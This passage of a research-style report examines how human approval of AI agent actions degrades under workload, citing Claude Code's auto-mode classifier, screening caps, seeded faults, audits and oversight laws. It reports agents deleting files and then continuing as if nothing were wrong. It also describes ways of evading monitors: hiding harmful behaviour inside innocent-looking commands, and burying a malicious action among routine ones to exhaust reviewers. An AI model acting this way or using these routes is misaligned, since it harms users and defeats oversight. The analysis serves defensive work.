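The participants could tell many of the actions apart, although they spent an average of about eight seconds on each. Plain descriptions probably helped. But they also saw few prompts, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, so the low-prevalence effect had little chance to appear. Before starting, they had answered questions about what they would let an assistant do, which may have made them more cautious. Some of the unrequested actions were also harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. The experiment shows that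 approval prompts can work under favorable conditions, but not which of those conditions matters most.

### The classifier that replaced the prompts

Auto mode in Claude Code is Anthropic's alternative to manual approval. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier. Its fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about those. As Anthropic described it in March, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

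In the March tests, the classifier mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A user who read the permission prompt would know whether they had agreed to that. Some of the 52 cases were in the sample because an employee had refused the action. Anthropic therefore wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

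Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than the experimental evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, it found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the systems flagged in each mode. For example, ten harmful sessions in each mode would produce these percentages if the systems had flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 automatic ones.

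Other researchers have tested the classifier for weak points. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used requests that left the target or the scope unclear. Wu, Chen and colleagues hid the harmful behavior inside a tool that an innocent-looking command would run. Each of the six existing safety systems they tested, including auto mode, let harm happen in at least 35% of those tasks. They were comparing these systems with one of their own, and they ran the auto mode classifier on an OpenAI model, so the result is better evidence about the method of judging a command by its text than about Anthropic's product.

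Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. By November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How users avoid being asked

Many users had stopped answering prompts before the default changed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that allows certain shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, but either way, at least about a quarter of users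 had given the agent permission to do almost anything.

62% had also at some point turned prompts off entirely or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts people saw, so it understates how much the agent did without anyone refusing.

A rule can be a sensible way to save attention. Someone who always allows the agent to run a particular test gains nothing from confirming it 50 times a day. But a rule often covers more than the action that prompted it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a command that replaces one word in one file. One of the options would have let the agent use the same editing command again without asking.

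Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily make people more careful with the remaining prompts. Another group in Yan's experiment chose "always", "never" or "ask" as the rule for whether the assistant could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action one by one. Part of the gap may be because the most cautious people chose "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But even counting the actions that those rules blocked, the group stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already done the checking.

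#### What public reports of damage show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or had flaws that would let them do so. They counted 158 confirmed incidents, including agents that erased entire drives. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision. A few involved both.

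In the reports, people had switched off the review more than twice as often as they had faced a prompt they couldn't judge. But the reports can't show how risky either situation is, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind ended without trouble. Dramatic losses are also more likely to be reported publicly, and some people may prefer not to mention that they clicked "yes". Failures in the agent software's own protections contributed to the incidents in 218 reports, more than twice as many as user review did.

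At least some of the loss was permanent in 40% of the cases where reports made clear whether the user could recover the files. Zhong and colleagues also found that the agent had carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% of the reports that described its reaction. Users therefore may not be able to rely on the agent to tell them about a mistake.

### Whether oversight declined or changed form

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a study of real usage that Anthropic published in February 2026, offers a more favorable interpretation. According to its summary, new users let Claude Code take every action without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message.) Perhaps experienced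 users had stopped checking each step and were watching for signs of trouble instead.

However, interruptions rise partly because users who turn the prompts off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and can only interrupt it. The Decoder, a technology news site, considers the rise small compared with the increase in freedom. Users who stay for hundreds of sessions may also have been more confident from the start. And since the product asked about everything by default at the time, some of the shift may just be users adjusting it to their taste, according to the study's text as reposted by The Greek Courier (2026).

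Surveys suggest that people watch their agents. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 69% said they interrupt or redirect the agent when necessary, and 52% check the result afterwards. About 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which would be a good use of limited attention if they do it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, so people may be less careful than they report.

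*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 203 developers, those who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often. It found no sign that they made up for this with other checks, as they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not significantly more careful about actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others.

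In the same survey, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% said they had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. That may be because dangerous commands are less common, but it fits with how often users reject plans. People seem to pay more attention to the overall direction of the work than to what each step could break.

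Oversight of the agent's direction probably changed form rather than declined. A developer who notices a bad approach after five minutes loses only those five minutes and can undo the changes. For damage that happens immediately, the change looks more like a decline. A command can delete a folder before anyone has time to interrupt, and a developer who checks the finished code won't see that the agent sent a password to somebody else. Only 20% of the developers that Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed kept or checked a log of what their agents had done.

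## Ways to keep review real with limited attention

Developers who switch off permission prompts save attention, but no human then checks the agent's actions. An organization can instead save attention by limiting each reviewer's load, sending fewer items to people, or having software pick out the items that most need a close look. It can also test whether reviewers are still reading, or give them a stronger reason to read.

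### Capping the load

A cap on items per reviewer directly addresses the cause of hurried review. If five reviewers together can properly handle 90 items a day and the organization caps them at 90, the 91st waits until someone has time. The cap prevents the organization from cutting the time per item without noticing, though it doesn't give reviewers any more attention.

The United States has a cap of this kind for people who examine Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer. Congress passed the underlying law in 1988, after newspaper reports about "Pap mills". *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) reports that some laboratories had been paying readers by the case or setting quotas of more than 200 slides a day. The limit is now 100 slides in no less than eight hours. Someone who reads for four hours may examine only 50, so readers must spend at least 4.8 minutes per slide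 on average.

One pathologist told Paxton that regulators chose the numbers without scientific backing. Other countries have lower limits. PathologyOutlines, an online reference for pathologists, lists 80 slides a day for Canada, 70 for Australia, 25 to 50 for Italy and 32 for the United Kingdom.

#### What happens above 100 slides

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, asked three readers to speed up over eight weeks. The readers checked 22 spots selected by an imaging system on each slide, and examined the whole slide if anything seemed abnormal. They started at their usual pace, then worked as fast as they felt was safe, then tried to go about 15% faster still.

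The readers went from 88 slides a day to 118, and their time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. The share of slides they called abnormal fell from 10.4% to about 8.6%, based on their individual counts (the paper's combined figure for the end is 8.3%). Colleagues rechecked every slide and found that the share of abnormal slides the readers had missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, though this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

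The readers seem to have become stricter about calling a slide abnormal. Of the slides they placed in the mildest category of abnormality, 59% tested positive for HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer, up from 48%, apparently because they were leaving out the more doubtful cases. In interviews, they said they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide.

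Levi and colleagues used the same design at another laboratory with a different imaging system. Elsheikh (2012) reports in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* that their readers went from 77 slides a day to 114, and abnormal findings fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. The study had only six readers, and because the fastest phase always came last, weariness with the experiment may have contributed to the drop.

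Accuracy may also suffer well below 100 slides a day. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* compared three large trials of imaging systems. The systems detected about 19% fewer abnormalities than unassisted readers who read at most 50 slides a day and spent at least six minutes on each, but 7% more than unassisted readers without those restrictions. The trials took place at different laboratories, so workload may not explain all of the difference.

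#### Whether the cap becomes a target

The federal *Interpretive Guidelines §493.1274(d)(2)* (2015) describe 100 as an absolute maximum that laboratories must not use as a performance target, and warn that not everyone can read that many accurately. Laboratories must also set a personal limit for each reader and reassess it every six months. Yet an experienced inspector told Paxton that 95 to 99% of readers had their personal limit set at the maximum. Laboratories were evidently seldom adjusting the limit to the reader.

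That doesn't prove readers were aiming for the maximum. Elsheikh describes a survey of 31 laboratories from around 2010, when readers could examine up to 200 slides a day with an imaging system. None averaged more than 140, and the hospital laboratories all averaged 80 or fewer. But large commercial laboratories, which probably face the most pressure to hurry, hardly took part.

Readers can also set their own targets. Elsheikh and colleagues told their three readers that the higher speeds were expectations, not quotas, but they set themselves a quota anyway, and two used a timer to keep pace. All three came to see their main task as getting through slides, and felt guilty about thinking less about the patients. An engineer whose company has announced a goal of doubling its merged pull requests could easily do the same.

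#### How the same cap came to allow less looking

Paxton dates the limit of 200 slides to 2003, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first imaging system. The FDA now counts a slide as half if the reader checks only the spots that the system selected, so 200 of these slides fit within the cap of 100. Reading 200 in eight hours leaves 144 seconds per slide. Elsheikh estimates that handling the slide and using the computer take 91 of those seconds, which leaves 53 to look at 22 spots, or 2.4 seconds each. At 100 slides a day, the reader would have 197 seconds to look. Doubling the number of slides cuts the looking time per slide by almost three-quarters because the other tasks take as long as before.

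The trials behind the 200-slide limit didn't show that anyone could work at that pace all day. The fastest reader read for less than five hours, and the reported 230 slides a day is that reader's pace scaled up to eight hours. An American Society of Cytopathology task force chaired by Elsheikh recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides per reader per day by the FDA's count, or 140 if readers check only the selected spots.

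A cap also needs someone to enforce it. The inspector who spoke to Paxton said he had never seen a laboratory catch one of its own readers exceeding the limit. He found the breaches himself with a calculator, and the laboratory had usually missed them because it checked the number of slides but not the hours. After a breach is found, the laboratory has to re-examine every slide that person read that day, which gives it a strong incentive to count properly.

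Pull requests would be harder to cap than slides because they vary much more in size. A limit of ten requests a day would encourage authors to combine small changes into large ones. A limit on changed lines would avoid that, but it would count a thousand lines of renamed variables the same as a thousand lines of new security code.

### Planting known faults

Airport screeners see almost no real bombs, so they have little reason to expect one in the next bag and seldom learn whether they would catch one. Threat image projection addresses both problems. Software inserts an artificial image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener flags it, the software reveals that it was artificial; otherwise, the software reports the miss. Over time, this produces a catch rate for each screener.

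Planted faults should also weaken the low-prevalence effect by making faults less rare. The reviewer in the earlier example, who has a d′ of 3 and uses the threshold that gives the fewest errors, catches about 6 of the 20 faulty items in 10,000. If the organization adds 184 planted faults, about 2% of the items are faulty, and the reviewer would catch about 12 of the 20 real ones. But the reviewer would also stop about 25 sound items instead of 2, and have 184 extra items to review.

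The calculation assumes that reviewers can't tell seeded faults from real ones and care about both equally. A screener who knows that nearly every threat on the screen is artificial may care less about them.

Experimental evidence supports exposing people to more targets. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested possible remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and most failed. But regular short bursts of practice, with frequent targets and full feedback, helped people keep a better threshold for reporting a target when they returned to searching for rare ones. It is harder to show that threat image projection helps screeners find real weapons, because nobody knows how many weapons get through.

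A good score on planted images also measures only one step of a security check. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. In some of these tests, the items were hidden on the body, where a bag X-ray would not have shown them.

#### Why checking approved items isn't enough

An organization can also have a second person recheck a random sample of approved items, but that person may miss the same faults as the first. Most US laboratories measure their readers' misses by rechecking slides that a reader passed. Based on these rechecks, most report catching well over 95% of abnormal slides, but large blinded studies found a rate of around 80%, according to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*. The recheck finds only about 30% of the mildest missed abnormalities and may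 find none of the more serious ones.

Suppose a reader catches 80 of 100 abnormal slides and the recheck finds 6 of the 20 misses. The laboratory then knows of 86 abnormal slides and calculates a catch rate of 93% instead of 80%. A less careful recheck would raise the calculated rate further. Seeded faults avoid this problem because the tester knows how many there are.

Laboratories in Canada and the United Kingdom get a similar benefit from real slides. Someone looks quickly at each slide before another person reads it in full. If the quick reader spots half of the abnormal slides that the full reader finds, they probably also spot about half of those the full reader misses. So if the quick reader finds 5 that the full reader missed, the full reader probably missed nearer 10. A software company could use an AI reviewer for the quick look and hide its results until the human reviewer had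 decided. The estimate would be too low if the AI reviewer tended to miss the same faults as people, as Anthropic's classifier seemed to.

#### Seeding other kinds of work

Seeds are easy to add to permission prompts, since a tester only has to change the displayed text, as in Anthropic's experiment. They are harder to add to code because someone has to invent a plausible fault and make sure it never reaches customers. The reviewer may also spend half an hour on a change that nobody intends to use.

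Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss a seeded test case a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results in performance evaluations. Reviewers would then have a strong reason to learn what the seeded cases look like.

### Sending the riskiest items to more people

Triage puts more attention where faults are most likely. MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, tested this in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. In the trial's AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and the program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

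Hernström and colleagues published the workload and detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening but before the next one is due. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at the screening, and others grew afterward.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
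|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. They correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so they didn't find the extra cancers just by recalling many more women.

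The interval cancers matter most for judging whether the lighter reading was safe, because some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, and finding more of those would make the AI group look better without helping anyone. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more in the AI group. But that range excludes an increase of more than 20%, which is what the researchers had set out to rule out.

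The trial doesn't show that triage alone produced the gain. The scores and marks may have helped radiologists notice cancers they would otherwise have missed, while cutting the second reading may have led them to miss a few others. The program could also make its own mistakes harder to catch, because a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who knows the score and seldom sees a cancer in that group. The overall results suggest that any such losses were smaller than the gains.

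Imaging systems also helped Pap smear readers find abnormalities, but Elsheikh concludes that reading more slides per day canceled out the benefit. MASAI saved work by reducing the number of readings, without asking radiologists to read each image faster.

A software company could use AI in the same way, sending changes that look risky to two engineers and the rest to one. It would first need a program that ranks risk well for its own code, and a record of later failures to check the rankings against. Unlike breast screening, it would also have to deal with attackers, who would try to make a change that hides a backdoor look low-risk.

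### Asking for approval less often

If every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking about harmless actions can make dangerous ones more likely to get through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a model of this for AI agents. A guard program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the guard escalates the rest, meaning that it sends them to a person. The person's reliability, r, depends on how many items they have already handled, ℓ:

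r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. For the first C items, reliability (r) is 100%, meaning the reviewer stops every dangerous action. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each item until it reaches a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 90% at the 30th item, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions, 83 of which Turan judged to need a person's approval or a block. A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalates it or because the tired reviewer misses it. With a higher threshold, the guard fails to escalate more dangerous actions, but the reviewer misses fewer of those it does escalate. Turan tried different thresholds to find the one that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

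| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of the actions lets about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions through, compared with 47 when every action is escalated.

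Turan assumed the capacity, the rate of decline and the floor rather than measuring anyone's fatigue, and the benefit of asking less often follows from those assumptions. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study of real reviewers, so the figures in the table should not be read as estimates of how many approvals a person can handle. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is also generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

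The result also depends on the order of the items. In the model, even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, so reviewing one more item never hurts by itself. The damage comes from harmless items that arrive before dangerous ones and use up the reviewer's capacity. If the reviewer could take the riskiest items first, adding low-risk ones at the end would do no damage, and escalating everything would be at least as safe as escalating only some items. Reviewers can sort a queue of pull requests this way, but they can't easily sort the actions of an agent that is waiting for permission, because each step depends on the one before.

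An attacker could exploit the reviewer's declining reliability by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In a simulation that assumes the same fatigue, if the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard escalates only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 before the reviewer's reliability starts to fall.

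#### Choosing what to ask about

Asking for approval less often helps only if the remaining requests cover the decisions that most need review. A report on managing the risks of AI agents by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describes a Singaporean framework that calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and anything else the user specifies. Irreversibility is a particularly useful test because people can correct a reversible mistake later if they notice it.

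Other ways to ask fewer questions include letting a classifier handle routine commands, as Claude Code now does, and asking users to approve the plan, which they refuse far more often than a single command. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. This lets the reviewer see how the actions fit together, but only after they have taken effect, so the agent has to work somewhere it can't do lasting damage.

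Bengio and colleagues also recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. But a poor reviewer makes an agent look more reliable than it is. If 20 of 1,000 actions are faulty and the reviewer notices 2, the recorded fault rate is 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. The organization might then relax its requirements because the reviewer missed 18 faults.

### Requiring people to understand what they approve

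Making reviewers think before they approve is meant to counter anchoring and make it harder to click "yes" automatically. The best evidence for this is the classroom experiment in which students accepted fewer flawed suggestions when they had to justify each decision. Mitchell and colleagues go further and propose that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI system's recommendation. They also suggest prompts at important moments, such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?"

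Mitchell and colleagues didn't test these proposals, and they note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. The effort also grows with the number of items. If each written reason takes one minute, 100 approvals take an extra 100 minutes. Reviewers would probably start pasting the same sentence each time, so the requirement is better suited to a few consequential decisions.

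#### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes checking how well people understand a sample of their work instead of checking at every approval. An independent expert chooses a substantial piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and studies it in advance. The people responsible then get short notice of a meeting, perhaps 90 minutes long, where they have to explain the design, how the software behaves and how they reached their conclusions, all without using AI to produce the answers.

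They don't all have to know everything, but at least one of them must be able to answer for each important aspect. They also don't have to explain what nobody in the field understands, such as the root causes of a model's behavior. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they can show that they understand it.

A single piece of work may contain many pull requests, so the cost of audits doesn't have to grow with the number of requests. If a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

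1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it is 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Finding one failure doesn't show how common failures are, though, because even at a 5% failure rate, 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding at least one. If all 17 pieces of work pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%. These figures are correct only if the auditor recognizes every failure.

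No company has yet tried these audits, so it is unclear how well auditors could tell real understanding from last-minute study. Under the proposal, audits would happen at short notice, and auditors would ask follow-up questions and judge what people understood when they approved the work. Companies would be barred from punishing individuals for failing, so people would have less reason to bluff. But an auditor who depends on the company for income or access may hesitate to fail anyone. Understanding a piece of work also doesn't guarantee that it is sound, since an engineer can explain a design well and still have overlooked a wrong value in the code.

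#### Breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforcing breaks, splitting long watches among several people, and moving reviewers between tasks. They also suggest that people regularly do their work without AI to keep the skills they need to judge its output.

How much rest helps depends on the task. Elsheikh reports that most Pap smear readers become less accurate after four hours, and the task force recommended at most seven hours of reading a day and breaks away from the microscope. But in the English breast-screening study, readers caught as large a share of cancers late in a session as at the start. Breaks would also have helped Anthropic's testers little, since they missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Rotating reviewers slows the work when it depends on context, because a reviewer who moves to an unfamiliar project needs more time to understand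 each change.

### Making meaningful review a legal duty

Organizations might ignore all of these remedies if rubber-stamping is cheaper and nobody objects. Several laws therefore require human reviewers to do more than sign off.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it, so an organization can't avoid the restriction just by having a clerk sign each decision. Human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence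 to change the decision.

This is close to asking whether approval is nominal, and is just as hard to establish from a record of approvals. The Polish job-center clerks who almost never changed a computer-generated profile seem to have made only a token gesture, but a regulator would also need to know how often a careful clerk would have disagreed. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how much the computer's result influenced the decision. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend.

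The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 explicitly defines a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act sets no minimum review time, but it allows the government to specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. It also permits more automated decisions than before, if the organization tells people about them and lets them contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. This reduces the temptation to pretend that someone reviewed every case. It also directs human attention to contested decisions, although many people never contest wrong decisions.

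Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. An amending law has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Article 14 sets no minimum review time or maximum workload. Its one numerical requirement is that, with some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it.

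California's law on health insurers, in force since January 2025, is more specific about what the reviewer must look at. An AI system may not deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. A doctor who signed batches of such denials without opening the files, as a former Cigna doctor described, could not meet that standard. The state's time limits for these decisions are deadlines, which protect patients from delay but may also encourage reviewers to hurry.

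None of these four laws limits how many decisions one person may review in a day or sets a minimum time for each. The decisions they cover vary far more than Pap smears do, so a single number would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. A regulator could still require organizations to record how many decisions each person reviews and how long the reviews take. Those records wouldn't prove that anyone had read carefully, but they would reveal an average review time as short as 1.2 seconds.

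## What tightly scoped delegation keeps when each review is perfunctory

Most remedies for rubber-stamping try to make reviewers more attentive, but an organization can also try to limit the harm when they aren't. In tightly scoped delegation, people give an AI system a small, specified task with limited powers and review each result. A developer might ask an agent to rename a function in one folder, without network access, instead of asking it to modernize the whole program. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposed framework from Google DeepMind, contrasts narrow tasks like this with open-ended delegation, in which the agent divides up a goal and chooses its own sub-goals.

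If a team runs 200 small tasks a day and barely reads the results, most of its approvals are nominal, even though having a person approve every task seems to keep people in charge. Whether the team still has control depends on how much of that control came from the approvals.

### Which parts of control need attention for every task

Control over delegated work has at least five parts, and only some of them take more attention as the number of tasks grows.

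| Part of control | Who or what does it | Attention needed as tasks multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | A person, or an AI system that divides up a larger goal | Grows with every task a person writes |
| Limiting the AI's powers | Software, under rules that a person sets | Little, unless tasks keep needing exceptions |
| Checking the result | A reviewer, sometimes with automated tests | Grows with every task |
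| Seeing the pattern across tasks | A person with records of many tasks | Grows slowly if software does the counting |
| Stopping or undoing the work | A person or an automatic cutoff | Little, until something goes wrong |

People often overlook how long it takes to choose tasks. Someone who spends two minutes writing each of 200 tasks a day needs 6 hours and 40 minutes before she reviews anything. She will probably give a general instruction instead and let an AI system divide it up. That hardly matters if the instruction is to correct the same address on 200 web pages. But if it is to increase sales, the system also decides what to do, and she has chosen much less than one might assume from the number of small tasks.

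Limits on what an agent can do scale better than human review because software can block the 200th attempt to reach the network as reliably as the first. Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions it needs for the task. An agent that passes part of its work to another should pass on only the permissions for that part.

When reviewers have too much to read, their checking fails. Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing work until each piece has a result that a person or a tool can verify precisely, for example with an automated test. This suits programming much better than legal work. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that software can check much of a program's output and that coding errors surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified person's judgment.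 Automated tests can also discourage people from checking the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

A stop button needs hardly any attention until someone has to press it, but that person must know that something is wrong. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They concluded that people can intervene meaningfully only if they know enough about the system, can see what it is doing and have enough control to act before a small divergence becomes a serious failure.

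### How limits can replace some of the checking

Suppose an agent can edit only a copy of one file. If the reviewer approves a bad edit, the team has one bad file and can restore the original. The agent has no access to the customer database, so it can't delete it, however careless the reviewer is. People also still decide the purpose of the work.

People can have this kind of control without watching the agent at work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists. People could arguably keep it under control by giving it separate lanes with no cyclists in them.

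Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, also want people to do more work beforehand. In their example, a research group leader has an AI agent that answers messages and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved every action, she would lose most of the benefit of having the agent. They propose that she instead write down what the agent is for, what it may do, what it should take into account and when it must hand a decision back to her. She would then check its record periodically and revise the instructions.

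A limit on each task doesn't limit the total, however. An agent that may spend $50 per task can spend $10,000 over 200 tasks. If the team also sets a daily limit of $500, it can lose at most $500 a day through the agent's spending, even if reviewers approve everything.

Mistakes also become harder to undo over time. A team can easily reverse this morning's change to a program, but reversing it becomes much harder once a month of other work depends on it. Some actions are irreversible from the start. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and call for stricter controls on sending.

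### Three kinds of fault in 200 tasks

Suppose software limits the damage from any one task to 1 unit, such as an hour of repair work. The table compares careful reviewers, who catch 90% of faulty results, with perfunctory reviewers, who catch 10%, as in the first section.

| Kind of fault | 90% catch rate | 10% catch rate | What else would reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated faults in 1% of tasks | Up to 0.2 units of damage a day | Up to 1.8 units of damage a day | A lower limit on damage per task |
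| The same fault in all 200 tasks | About 180 tasks flagged | About 20 tasks flagged | Someone who connects the flags and corrects the rest |
| Harm from steps that are each acceptable | None flagged | None flagged | Totals and comparisons across tasks |

#### Isolated faults

If 1% of the day's 200 tasks are faulty, careful reviewers miss an average of 0.2 of the two faulty tasks and perfunctory reviewers miss 1.8. Careful review therefore prevents at most 1.6 more units of damage a day than perfunctory review.

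Careful review, at 20 minutes per task, would take about 67 hours a day, or the full time of 11 reviewers who each have six hours. A one-minute glance at every task would take a little over three hours. The extra 63 hours are worthwhile only if a unit of damage is as bad as losing about 40 hours of work. If a unit takes only an hour to repair, the team is right to let its reviewers skim.

This is the best case for tight scoping, but it depends on the limit holding. Suppose one in every 1,000 faults gets past the limit and does 1,000 units of damage. On average, this would double the damage from missed faults. Perfunctory reviewers would miss one of these faults about every 560 working days, so the team could work for two years without any sign that the limit was unreliable.

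#### The same fault everywhere

Many poor reviews can together be very good at detecting a recurring error. If an agent applies an outdated tax rate in all 200 tasks, and each review has an independent 10% chance of catching the error, the chance that nobody flags it is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. On average, the first flag comes at the tenth task. Even with a catch rate of 1%, the chance of at least one flag is 87%.

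But reviewers' mistakes are seldom independent. If one person reviews all 200 tasks and there is a 10% chance that she knows the new tax rate, the chance that she flags any of them is 10%. With ten such reviewers, the chance that at least one of them flags a task is 65%. A fault that appears in every result may also come to look normal. Baum and colleagues note that anomalies become familiar to people who monitor automated systems.

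Someone also has to act on the flags. If reviewers flag 20 tasks and the team corrects only those, the other 180 errors go through and do up to 180 units of damage, as much as isolated faults do in 100 days. If someone sees the first flag, checks other tasks for the same error and corrects every instance, the damage could be close to zero. This takes little attention, but the team needs a shared record of why reviewers rejected work, and someone has to read it.

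#### Harm from acceptable steps

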